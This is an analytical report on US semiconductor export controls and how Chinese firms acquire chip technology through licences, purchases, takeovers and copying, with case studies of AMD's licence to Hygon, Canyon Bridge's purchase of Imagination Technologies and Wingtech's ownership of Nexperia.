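# US chip export controls and how China acquires semiconductor technology: licences, purchases, takeovers and reverse-engineering

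## What the controls cover and how technology crosses borders

Since 2018 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced computer chips, the machines that make them and the related know-how. Under these export controls, a seller needs government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. BIS first restricted exports to individual Chinese companies, then in October 2022 began restricting whole classes of chips and machines bound for anywhere in China.

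Before that the trade was fairly open. In 2014 the Chinese government adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. US sales of chipmaking machines to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Those figures leave out machines that went through third countries.

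A firm can acquire a technology by buying machines, licensing a design, buying the company that owns it, hiring people who know it, or reverse-engineering a product, which means taking it apart and rebuilding it to work out how to make it. Chinese buyers were bidding for Western chip companies well before 2022, and governments stopped some of those bids. In September 2017, President Trump blocked the sale of Lattice Semiconductor, a US chip designer, to a fund with Chinese state backing. These dates make it less obvious that the controls pushed Chinese firms away from licences and purchases and toward takeovers and reverse-engineering, as is commonly claimed.

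### From design to finished AI chip

A chip starts as a design, which engineers create as a set of files using electronic design automation software. They combine their own circuits with ready-made circuit blocks, often licensed from specialist firms. Three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) sell most of this software. A new competitor would have to match decades of code and tune its tools to the manufacturing process of each plant that might build the chip.

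The controls also cover chipmaking machines. Some deposit thin films of material on a silicon wafer, others etch parts of the film away, and lithography machines print the pattern that determines which parts are etched. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that matter here use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and print finer features. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so these machines need a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, and very few suppliers can polish such mirrors. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV machines (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*). Only a handful of chipmakers can afford one, which leaves little room for a second seller.

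Chip fabrication plants cost billions of dollars. A foundry manufactures chips for other firms, and the largest is Taiwan's TSMC. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months before a saw cuts it into separate chips, or dies, and one bad step can ruin many of them. The foundry with the most orders gets the most practice at finding faults, so more of its dies work, its costs fall and it wins more orders. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process by a figure in nanometres (14 nm, 7 nm), but the figure no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

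AI chips also need memory that can supply data quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin memory dies connected by vertical wiring. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate its production, for much the same reasons of experience and cost. In the last step, a packaging plant mounts the processor and memory side by side on a shared base to make an AI chip of the kind Nvidia sells. Nvidia keeps its hold on that market partly because programmers have spent years writing AI code for its chips and would have to rework it for a rival's.

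Allen and Goldston cite an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more. The United States is strong in chip design, design software and several kinds of chipmaking machine, but it has no maker of EUV lithography machines and depends on Asian plants for the most advanced fabrication.

### Who needs an export licence

"Licence" has two meanings in this field. An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item. A technology licence is a private contract in which the owner of a design, patent or process lets another firm use it for a fee. Some deals need both. A US company that agrees to share a controlled design with a Chinese customer must get an export licence before it sends the files. Software renewals can also fall under export controls, because the rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce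 Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) cover software keys, the codes a vendor sends when a customer renews its right to use a program.

Some controls apply to specific items. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and in October 2022 BIS added high-end AI chips and certain chipmaking machines to it.

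Other controls depend on who receives the item. The Entity List names organisations and people that the US government believes are involved, or are likely to become involved, in activities contrary to its national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. The committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). A listing can cover every item under US jurisdiction, including ordinary goods that unlisted companies can buy freely.

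A control can also depend on what the buyer will do with the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out which Chinese plants count as advanced:

- plants making logic chips (processors) of the 16 or 14 nm generation or finer, with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon;
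- plants making DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less (half the spacing between neighbouring lines);
- plants making flash storage with 128 layers or more.

A pump that isn't on any control list still needs an export licence if it is going to such a plant. The same rules also bar US citizens and companies from supporting advanced production in these plants without a licence, even when none of the machines there are American.

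The foreign direct product rule extends these controls outside the United States. It covers foreign-made goods when their maker used US technology, software or equipment. BIS applied it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in 2020, after which a foundry in Taiwan that used US machines needed US permission to make Huawei's chips. In December 2024 BIS extended the approach to chipmaking machines. A foreign product bound for China is ordinarily outside US jurisdiction if controlled US parts make up no more than a quarter of its value. For the machines in the 2024 rules the limit is zero, so a single US-origin chip inside a machine brings it under US jurisdiction. Since a chip counts as US-origin if its manufacturer used US machines, Allen and Goldston conclude that practically every chip in the world qualifies. BIS exempted countries whose own controls align with the US ones. It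 needs their help in any case, because allied governments generally have the power to impose some chip controls but often lack anything like the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule.

Exports that require a licence can still be approved. Officials may review an application case by case, or they may apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. In October 2022 BIS set that presumption for advanced plants under Chinese ownership and promised case-by-case review for plants in China that belong to multinationals. How much can be exported depends on the detailed terms. For SMIC, China's largest foundry, the restrictive policy covered technology finer than the 10 nm generation, while technology at 14 nm and above needed no licence, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also cites reports that BIS approved exports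 worth over $100 billion to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Huawei was on the Entity List for that whole period and SMIC from December 2020. Actual shipments may have been much smaller than the value approved, but the reported approvals suggest that being on the list did not amount to a complete ban.

Another weakness of the Entity List is that it applies only to the organisations it names. Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese state-backed consortium in November 2020 and reportedly transferred some research teams and technology with it. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with US suppliers. In September 2025 BIS extended the controls to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, then suspended the change. The extension would not have covered Honor even if it had stayed in force, because Huawei no longer owned the company.

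### Investment screening

Export controls apply to things that leave a country, but a foreign buyer can take over a company without at first moving its patents, staff or plants. Governments therefore review such takeovers separately, on security grounds. The US reviewing body is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs. It can clear a deal, negotiate conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it or order the buyer to sell. Congress widened CFIUS's powers in August 2018, in the same defence act that gave BIS its current export-control statute.

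CFIUS approval does not free a Chinese owner from export controls, and its new US subsidiary still needs an export licence to send controlled designs to the parent. But much useful knowledge is not on any control list, and ownership gives access to it. CFIUS also has limited reach abroad. When a Chinese investor bid for the German equipment maker Aixtron in 2016, President Obama could prohibit only the purchase of its US business, though that was enough to end the deal. If a European company has little business in the US, its own government decides whether to allow a takeover.

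Since January 2025 the United States has also restricted US investment in Chinese advanced chips and certain kinds of AI.

### The main measures, 2018 to November 2026

- 13 August 2018. The Export Control Reform Act put BIS's powers on a firmer legal footing. Edward Royce, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, said it would close gaps that could let AI and advanced chips reach "potential adversaries such as Beijing".
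- 30 October 2018. BIS put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, to protect the supply of components for US military systems, as Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross explained in a statement that Fortune (2018) reported.
- May 2019. BIS listed Huawei on national security grounds, citing alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran.
- 24 June 2019. BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon, three chip affiliates and an army-owned institute, because Sugon had acknowledged military customers and the institute's mission was military modernisation.
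- May 2020. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, again on national security grounds.
- December 2020. BIS listed SMIC and published a separate list of military end users, in both cases to keep US technology from China's armed forces.
- August 2022. BIS restricted software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, as Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) records; the software counted as a dual-use item, with military as well as civilian applications.
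- 7 October 2022. BIS controlled advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines and US persons' support for advanced plants across China, naming weapons of mass destruction, military decision-making and human rights abuses as its concerns.
- 17 October 2023. BIS tightened the chip thresholds and required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives weapons, electronic warfare and signals intelligence among the reasons.
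- 2 December 2024. BIS added controls on 24 types of machine and on HBM, and listed 140 more organisations, to hold back chips for advanced weapons and military AI.
- January 2025. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant to stop China from reaching AI computing power through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- May 2025. BIS required export licences for chip-design software sold to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for US firms.
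- 30 September 2025. BIS extended its lists to majority- and half-owned affiliates, to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries. The rule has been dormant since November 2025 and stays so until 10 January 2027 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
- 15 January 2026. BIS loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. The purpose given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) was national security and a stronger American technology industry.
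- 19 November 2026. BIS brought remote use of AI chips in foreign data centres under control, so that Chinese firms could not get around the limits on shipments, a national security aim set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

In July 2026, members of Congress moved to add three more China-focused control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

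Most of the controls on this list had military reasons, but there were always other reasons too. The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) also cited the threat that Jinhua's new factory posed to the business of US memory suppliers. By December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's stated objectives were to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a home-grown Chinese chip industry. These objectives can conflict. If a Chinese firm has to spend years replacing a US machine, the delay serves the first objective, but China may end up with its own machine industry, which defeats the second. The 2025 reversal on design software fits neither objective and looks like trade bargaining.

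### Channels and what each conveys

In this report, a channel is a route by which technology reaches a firm. Channels differ in what they deliver, which may be a finished product, written designs or tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is the skill that experienced people have and that drawings and patents do not convey.

| Channel | What the firm gets | What it does not get | Main US obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
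| Technology licence | Written designs, the right to use them, some help from the owner | The ability to design the next version | Export licence, if the technology is controlled |
| Purchase of goods | A finished product | Knowledge of how to make it | Export licence |
| Takeover | Patents, drawings, plants and staff | The skill of anyone who resigns | Investment screening, then export control |
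| Hiring | Tacit knowledge | Lawful use of the old employer's secrets | Limits on US persons; trade-secret law |
| Copying | Whatever engineers can infer from the product | Production steps that leave no trace in it | Patent law; export controls on parts |
| Rental | Use of a product for a time | The product itself | The November 2026 rule on remote access |
| Illegal diversion | A finished product, sent to a buyer or country other than the one declared | Reliable servicing | Criminal and civil penalties |

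Tacit knowledge is easy to underrate. Intel had all the documents for its manufacturing processes and still had trouble moving a process from one plant to another. It adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which a new plant duplicated the original in as much detail as possible, because engineers could not be sure which details mattered. A firm working from a patent or a disassembled machine has much less information than Intel had.

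One channel can also help another. The maker of a big machine usually sends engineers to install it and teach the customer's staff to run it, so the buyer gains some skill along with the hardware. Owning a machine also makes it easier to copy, because the buyer can take it apart.

### How closing a channel causes delay

In an invented example, a Chinese chipmaker wants an etching tool. Buying the tool would take 1 year, buying the company that makes it 3 years, and copying it 8 years. If all three channels are open, the firm buys the tool and has it after a year.

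Now Washington bans the sale. The fastest remaining channel is the takeover, so the firm gets its tool after 3 years, a delay of 2. If a government blocks the takeover as well, only copying is left. That takes 8 years, and the delay is 7. In general:

delay = time by the fastest channel still open − time by the fastest channel before the controls

Blocking the takeover adds five years of delay here, but only because the sale was already banned. If the firm could still have bought the tool, blocking the takeover would have caused no delay. A series of failed takeovers is therefore weak evidence about delay unless we know what else the buyers could do. The delay also depends on when the firm starts copying the tool. If it had started three years before both channels closed, it would have finished five years after they closed, and the delay would have been four years instead of seven. Firms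 may start early because BIS takes time to prepare new controls and firms often expect them.

The arithmetic leaves out cost, and eight years of copying may cost far more than the purchase would have. It also treats the three results as the same tool, though a copy might process fewer wafers an hour or ruin more of them. It ignores scale, since a takeover brings a factory that can build hundreds of tools, while a successful copy may be a single prototype. It also assumes that copying works. If there is a one-in-four chance that the engineers never manage it, the 7-year delay applies only if they succeed. If they fail, the firm goes without the tool until another channel opens.

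## Hygon and Imagination: licensing a design compared with buying the designer

In 2016 AMD, a US chip designer, licensed one of its processor designs to Hygon, a joint venture in China. A year later Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm investing Chinese state money, bought a whole design company, Imagination Technologies of Hertfordshire, England. Both deals came years before the broad US chip controls. The US government cut off Hygon's licence after three years, but Hygon still became one of China's main processor companies. Imagination was running short of cash by 2026.

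### What AMD handed over

An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. Most servers and PCs use one called x86, and programs built for x86 do not run directly on other kinds of processor. Intel created x86. AMD makes x86 chips under a patent agreement with Intel that bars AMD from sub-licensing the technology. Design & Reuse's *AMD Licenses x86 To China* said Intel might challenge AMD's Chinese deal for that reason.

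AMD's partner was THATIC, a holding company. Its owners included the supercomputer maker Sugon, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences strongly supported it, according to WikiChip's *THATIC*. The partners set up two companies in Chengdu. AMD held 51% of the first, known as HMC, and 30% of the second, Hygon, as Tom's Hardware's *China Finds Zen* reported, and THATIC held the rest of both. HMC received AMD's design and dealt with GlobalFoundries, the US foundry that made the chips. Hygon added its own elements, packaged the chips and sold them in China. (THATIC later took the name Hygon as well, and "Hygon" below means the whole group.)

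The Intel agreement explains the split. With 51% of HMC, AMD could treat it as a subsidiary and argue that the x86 technology had stayed within AMD's group of companies. In its accounts for investors, however, AMD did not count HMC as a company it controlled, because it could not direct HMC's products or sales on its own.

*A Deep Dive into Zen-based Hygon Dhyana Processors*, a technical review of the chips that resulted from the deal, reports that AMD licensed one core design (a core is the part of a processor that executes instructions) and one layout for the chip around it. The core was the first generation of Zen, which AMD had spent about four years developing. HMC got no general right to create x86 processors, although early coverage often described the deal as a sale of x86 to China. AMD was officially "hands-off" after the transfer.

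The price was $293 million plus royalties, and AMD had already received $52 million when Design & Reuse described the deal. The money mattered to AMD, which had lost $660 million in 2015. Burt (2018) reported in *Chinese Company Building x86 Chips Under Joint Venture With AMD* that Hygon was already producing server processors modelled on AMD's Epyc line by July 2018.

The technology licence gave Chinese customers a domestic supplier, and chips with Chinese encryption standards in place of AMD's. It didn't give them faster servers, because they could buy Epyc chips from AMD at the time. One US measure may have made the licence more attractive. In February 2015 BIS put several Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The AMD deal followed fourteen months later. If the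 listing prompted the deal, an export control pushed a Chinese buyer from buying chips toward licensing technology, which is not the shift people usually describe. But the only evidence for a link is the order of events, and even that is shaky because THATIC already existed in October 2014, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hygon Information Technology*.

### What the June 2019 listing stopped

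In June 2019 BIS added Sugon and three chip affiliates to the Entity List: HMC, Hygon's Chengdu design company and a firm BIS called Higon. AMD, an American company, therefore owned 51% of a business on the list. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US-EU Export Controls and Sanctions Alert* (2019), BIS described Sugon as the majority owner of Higon and as a leader in China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second.

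The listing applied to suppliers anywhere in the world, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained. Without an export licence, the listed companies could no longer get design files or engineering help from AMD, updates to American design software, or chips from GlobalFoundries' US plants.

Hygon probably lost less than the listing suggests, at least in designs. A few weeks earlier AMD had said that the technology licence covered a single generation and that it would transfer nothing newer, so the listing prohibited transfers that AMD had already decided not to make. It could not undo the transfer of files that HMC already had, and AMD's accounts for 2022 and 2023 still show licensing income from the venture.

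American critics accused AMD of giving away technology that China's military could use. AMD replied that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments from 2015, that no agency had objected, and that Commerce had told it the technology was not restricted. This is a fair defence of AMD's conduct, but it also means that the US government could have stopped the deal and let it through, then decided three years after it was signed that the recipients were a security risk.

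### What Hygon has built since

Hygon released further generations of server processors after the listing and sold shares on the Shanghai stock exchange in August 2022. Its first chips had up to 32 cores. Plans that became public in 2025 showed a processor with 128, a number AMD had reached in 2023. Core counts are a poor guide to how fast each core runs, so we can't use them to judge how far Hygon is behind. But the increase shows that Hygon could develop the design without AMD.

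By spending heavily on research and development, Hygon seems to have overcome the usual objection to technology licences, that the customer learns to use a design but never learns to make the next one. The encyclopedia entry puts this spending at nearly 70% of sales, which fits the years before the share sale, when sales were still small. Revenue reached 9.16 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) in 2024. It is harder to say whether Hygon's recent cores are new designs or heavily revised copies of Zen, because outsiders mostly rely on the company's own descriptions.

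Hygon also makes AI accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. It calls them deep computing units and has sold them since about 2021. Their software is compatible with ROCm, AMD's software for programming its graphics chips, but this is weak evidence for some observers' view that the hardware also descends from AMD's. AMD publishes most of ROCm openly, and a newcomer has good reason to copy an interface that programmers already know. According to the technical review, the 2016 technology licence covered a processor core and a chip layout but not a graphics design.

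### From Lattice to Imagination

In September 2017, President Trump blocked Canyon Bridge from buying Lattice. Nine days later, Canyon Bridge announced an agreed offer for Imagination.

Imagination designs graphics processors and licenses the designs to companies that build them into phones, cars and computers. It was cheap in 2017 because Apple, its most important customer, had decided to drop its designs, and its share price had collapsed. Canyon Bridge bought the company for £550 million. According to the BBC's *China's investment spree in UK gave it access to military-grade technology*, the fund behind the purchase had a single investor, Yitai Capital, whose largest stakeholder was China Reform, a state body that reports to China's State Council.

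CFIUS could have been an obstacle again, because Imagination owned MIPS, a processor business in California, but Imagination sold MIPS separately to an American investor. The rest of the company was mostly British, so the decision fell to the British government. It had fewer powers over takeovers in 2017 than it has now, and it let the sale proceed.

Ron Black, who became Imagination's chief executive after the takeover, says Canyon Bridge assured him that China Reform was a passive investor, but he later came to think the fund's structure ruled this out. A normal private equity fund has many investors and owns many companies, so no single investor can dictate to the managers, but this fund had only one investor and one company. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a parliamentary hearing in London, Black estimated the managers' fees at roughly $20 million a year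 by applying the industry's usual 2% to a fund of about $1 billion. He said China Reform would "turn off the management fees" when it wanted something done differently. Managers with only one client have to listen to that client whatever the fee is.

### The dispute over the board

Black says that in 2019 China Reform invited him to a teahouse in Beijing late on a Sunday, with no one from Canyon Bridge present. He says China Reform's representative asked him to work for it directly, transfer the British engineers' knowledge to Chinese engineers and then lay the British engineers off. He refused. China Reform has not commented on the allegation, and Canyon Bridge told the BBC that it and its advisers alone had led the Imagination purchase.

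In April 2020 Imagination called an emergency board meeting to appoint four directors representing China Reform, and the British government intervened to halt it, as Dahad (2020) reported in the trade magazine EE Times. eeNews Analog's *Management threat stalls China’s Imagination coup* offers a more ordinary motive for the appointments. Imagination was looking for money to expand, and China Reform, a possible source, would have wanted tighter control in return. Investors often ask for board seats when they put in more money. Black objected that the four knew nothing about semiconductors and seemed to have only their ties to China Reform in common.

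Black and other executives resigned on 6 April. The board persuaded Black to stay and told staff that it was business as usual, then dismissed him on 10 April. Imagination announced that he was to "step down" and that Ray Bingham, its executive chairman, would replace him. The same statement promised more investment in the UK, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imagination Technologies Commits To The UK As It Looks To Accelerate Growth*. China Reform did not get its four seats that month, but Bingham was a partner at Canyon Bridge, the firm that managed China Reform's money.

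Black sued for unfair dismissal and won. The Employment Tribunals found in *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others* (2026) that he was dismissed mainly for making protected disclosures, the legal term for whistleblowing. The tribunal also found that Bingham, who had wanted to keep Black, went along with the other directors partly because of pressure from China Reform, which suggests that China Reform was not a passive investor.

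The tribunal held Black 20% to blame, because he had co-ordinated the executives' resignations and brought the company bad publicity, and it thought he would have left within six months anyway. He had put his losses at $257 million, but the award in the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited* (2026) was $1,997,257. These rulings concern why Imagination dismissed Black and what it owed him, and don't establish that anyone transferred technology to China.

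### Technology licences to Chinese chip designers

Imagination licensed its BXT graphics design, for PCs and cloud-gaming servers, to the Chinese companies Innosilicon and Moore Threads, according to Byrne in *Imagination's GPU Adds DirectX 11*. These deals are not suspicious in themselves, since Imagination makes its money by licensing designs and needed customers after losing Apple.

The dispute is about how much technology Chinese firms received along with the designs. UK-China Transparency, a British research group, accused Imagination's managers and Canyon Bridge of helping to transfer key technology to Chinese firms that now compete with Imagination. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology* names the firms as Moore Threads, Innosilicon and Biren. Two whistleblowers made similar claims about the Moore Threads and Biren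 deals, according to Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China*.

An ordinary customer gets a finished circuit block and places it in a chip largely unchanged. A customer with an architectural licence, a broader kind of technology licence, may design its own versions, so it needs to know why the block works as well as how to connect it. If Imagination's engineers spent months teaching that to Chinese customers, the technology licences could have given them much of what China Reform had allegedly asked Black to move.

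Imagination denies this. It told the BBC that it had always complied with export and trade laws in its licensing, and that its technology is not used in military products. It may well have complied, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a company can lawfully teach a customer a great deal. The BBC reports as fact that Imagination's technology went to China after Black left, which is certainly right if it means designs under technology licences. The public evidence for the larger claim, that the engineers' know-how went too, is mostly insiders' testimony. Black told Parliament that Sam Dunning of UK-China Transparency had found people who took part in a full transfer, but this is second-hand, and Black had been in dispute with the company for six years.

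Export controls have trouble with such cases even when everyone is honest about them. Black gave an example at the hearing, recorded in Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence · 19 May 2026 · HC 124* (2026). One company licenses a customer a graphics design meant for consumer electronics. A separate company sells the same customer design services and shows it how to widen the chip's data connections and adapt the chip to military surveillance. Each contract is legal, but together they deliver a military chip. Black wants a law that considers the parties' intentions, though intentions are much harder to prove than shipments. Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer at the same hearing, said the United States treats the release of controlled technology to certain foreign nationals as an export even when it happens on American soil, while British rules would not necessarily cover it.

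Jeremy Fleming, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, told the BBC that the UK had been "far too free" in opening strategic industries. Observing China's *The Imagination Technologies Case and Lord Mandelson's Vetting* (2026) is less critical, arguing that the government has made progress and should not be accused of ignoring the problem, but that too much remains to be done. Black says he warned two members of Parliament and GCHQ before he resigned, and that none of them acted. The government did act once the resignations made the matter public, so it seems to have failed by being slow more than by being indifferent.

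Moore Threads and Biren could not make full use of what they had learned, because BIS put both on the Entity List in October 2023 and applied the foreign direct product rule to them. TSMC, the best foundry, could no longer make their chips without an export licence.

### The takeover wave of 2014 to 2018

Canyon Bridge was one of many Chinese bidders. China's 2014 chip plan came with a large state investment fund, and buyers with state or state-linked money looked for companies to acquire in the United States and Europe. The table leaves out many smaller deals.

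| Target | Bidder | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, US memory maker | Tsinghua Unigroup | 2015 | Micron declined, expecting CFIUS to object |
| ISSI, US memory designer | Group led by Summitview Capital | 2015 | Completed |
| OmniVision, US maker of camera chips | Group led by Hua Capital | 2015–16 | Completed for $1.9 billion |
| Lumileds, LED business of Philips | GO Scale Capital | 2015–16 | Philips gave up after CFIUS objected |
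| Fairchild, US maker of power chips | China Resources and Hua Capital | 2015–16 | Fairchild chose a lower American bid |
| Mattson, US maker of chipmaking machines | Beijing E-Town | 2015–16 | Completed for about $300 million |
| Aixtron, German maker of chipmaking machines | Fujian Grand Chip | 2016 | Collapsed after President Obama's order |
| Nexperia, Dutch chipmaker | JAC Capital and Wise Road | 2016–17 | Completed; the Chinese firm Wingtech later bought it |
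| Lattice, US chip designer | Canyon Bridge | 2016–17 | President Trump blocked it |
| Imagination, British graphics designer | Canyon Bridge | 2017 | Completed |
| Xcerra, US maker of chip-testing machines | Hubei Xinyan | 2017–18 | Withdrawn when CFIUS would not clear it |

Six of these eleven bids failed, but presidents issued orders against only two. The Fairchild case shows why counting only formal blocks understates the effect of CFIUS reviews. The Chinese group offered $21.70 a share, but Fairchild accepted $20, nearly 8% less, from the American firm ON Semiconductor because it thought CFIUS might stop the Chinese bid. CFIUS never ruled on that bid.

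The law that widened CFIUS's powers in August 2018 came too late to stop any of these deals. It extended reviews to some minority stakes that give an investor access to sensitive technology, and it made some filings compulsory. CFIUS's annual reports show that Chinese investors still filed fewer full notices across all industries, falling from 60 in 2017 to 55 in 2018, 25 in 2019 and 17 in 2020. Some buyers must have stopped trying for deals they expected to lose. But Beijing had also begun to restrict money leaving the country in late 2016, and these figures can't separate the two causes. The BBC dates the peak of Chinese overseas investment to 2016 and 2017, and reports tighter screening in the United States, Germany and Italy by 2018 and in the UK in 2022.

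This order of events is a serious problem for the claim that export controls drove Chinese firms to takeovers. The wave of takeovers was over more than four years before the October 2022 controls, and had mostly ended before BIS listed Fujian Jinhua in October 2018 or Huawei in 2019. The controls could have caused it only if buyers foresaw them in 2014 and acted on that, and there is little sign that they did. A few bidders may have had older, narrower restrictions in mind, such as the 2015 listing of the supercomputing centres, but those do not explain bids for makers of camera chips and LEDs. The 2014 plan explains the wave much better, since it was meant to build a domestic industry and provided the money.

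By the time the United States imposed broad chip export controls in 2022, investment screening had largely blocked Chinese takeovers of American chip companies and made takeovers in Europe harder. A Chinese firm that lost access to an American product that year could not easily buy the company that made it.

### Technology licence or takeover?

The technology licence was cheaper than the takeover. AMD's fee was $293 million plus royalties, while Canyon Bridge paid about $740 million for Imagination at the exchange rate of the time. A buyer can resell a company, so the true cost of a takeover is the purchase price less whatever the company is still worth. Imagination may not be worth much. Its revenue fell by 39.7% in 2025 to $65.1 million, partly because a long-term customer contract ended, according to Telecompaper's *Imagination Technologies revenue hit by end of long-term contract*. In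 October 2026 the company said that it had lacked the cash its loan terms required and warned of "material uncertainty" about its future, though it also reported stronger trading, according to Ingham (2026), in *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future*. The takeover looks poor as a financial investment, but if the aim was to bring know-how to China, the company's accounts don't measure the return.

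An owner can in principle do far more than a licensee, including choosing the chief executive, setting each customer's terms and seeing all the company's designs. As a licensee, HMC received only what AMD chose to provide, and AMD stopped at one generation. But an owner has less control than its shareholding suggests when the company is in a country that distrusts the owner. China Reform's attempt to use its power over Imagination set off resignations, newspaper stories and a government intervention, and then a lawsuit that lasted until 2026.

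The biggest advantage of a takeover should be tacit knowledge, because the staff come with the company. Black told Parliament that Imagination's value lay in 35 years of accumulated knowledge, and that what mattered at Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip plant, was the 200 people who knew how to run it. But a fund that buys a company cannot absorb that knowledge. People in China have to learn it, so the alleged transfer from Imagination ran through technology licences to Moore Threads and others. Hygon had engineers working on a product to a deadline from the start. They got less help from the original designers but probably learned more from it. Two cases are too few to generalise from, and Hygon also had state backing and a protected market for its servers.

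The channels also differ in how easily a government can close them after a deal is done. BIS cut off HMC by publishing a notice. To undo a takeover, a government has to force the owner to sell. Britain's current screening law, in force since January 2022, covers only deals completed from November 2020 onward, and Imagination was sold three years before that. In both cases the government could block only transfers that had not yet happened. Hygon kept the Zen files, and engineers who have learned how a graphics processor works keep that knowledge after the technology licence ends.

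## Nexperia: a European chipmaker under Chinese ownership

Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, had been Chinese-owned for more than eight years when the Dutch government acted against its owner in September 2025. The resulting dispute split the company into two halves that no longer supply each other, and left some carmakers short of parts. Courts in both countries were still issuing orders about it in November 2026.

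Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other parts that switch or protect electric circuits and are much simpler than AI processors. It makes more than 110 billion of them a year, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026). Its 2025 revenue was $2.04 billion, or about two cents per part, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Officials call these parts legacy chips, an informal name for simple chips made with older processes.

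Nexperia began as part of the Dutch electronics company Philips. The Chinese investors JAC Capital and Wise Road bought it in 2017, then sold it to Wingtech, a Chinese company that assembled phones for other brands. Wingtech paid more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) in stages between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

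### From Newport to the affiliates rule

In July 2021 Nexperia took over Newport Wafer Fab, the Welsh chip plant, where it was already a customer and minority shareholder. Unlike the sale of Imagination, this purchase was recent enough to fall under Britain's screening law, and in November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the plant. They were mostly concerned about more advanced chips the plant might make later, and about access to the expertise of nearby chip firms. A year later the American company Vishay agreed to buy the plant for $177 million.

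The Newport order was one of several incidents that led Nexperia's managers to approach the Dutch economics ministry in late 2023, according to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025). The managers wanted Nexperia to be recognised as a Dutch company. Nexperia and the ministry agreed on ways to protect the company's know-how and patents, and Nexperia promised to reorganise the group, according to the law firm CMS in *Europe's chip crisis* (2026).

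In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Wingtech, JAC Capital and Wise Road to the Entity List. All three had owned Nexperia at some point. In *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), BIS accused them of helping the Chinese government acquire chipmakers that Western defence industries depend on, with the aim of moving those companies to China. BIS more often lists companies for what they make or whom they supply, but here it objected to takeovers, including those of Nexperia, which no government had blocked.

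The listing did not cover Nexperia itself. The affiliates rule, which BIS released on 29 September 2025, was due to change that by covering companies at least half-owned by listed ones. The rule counts stakes held through other firms and adds all the stakes together, as the law firm Skadden explains in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). A company would therefore be covered if one listed firm owned 30% of it and another owned 20%. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, so after a short transition Nexperia would have needed an export licence for every item under US jurisdiction, including ordinary spare parts, and BIS would have presumed denial.

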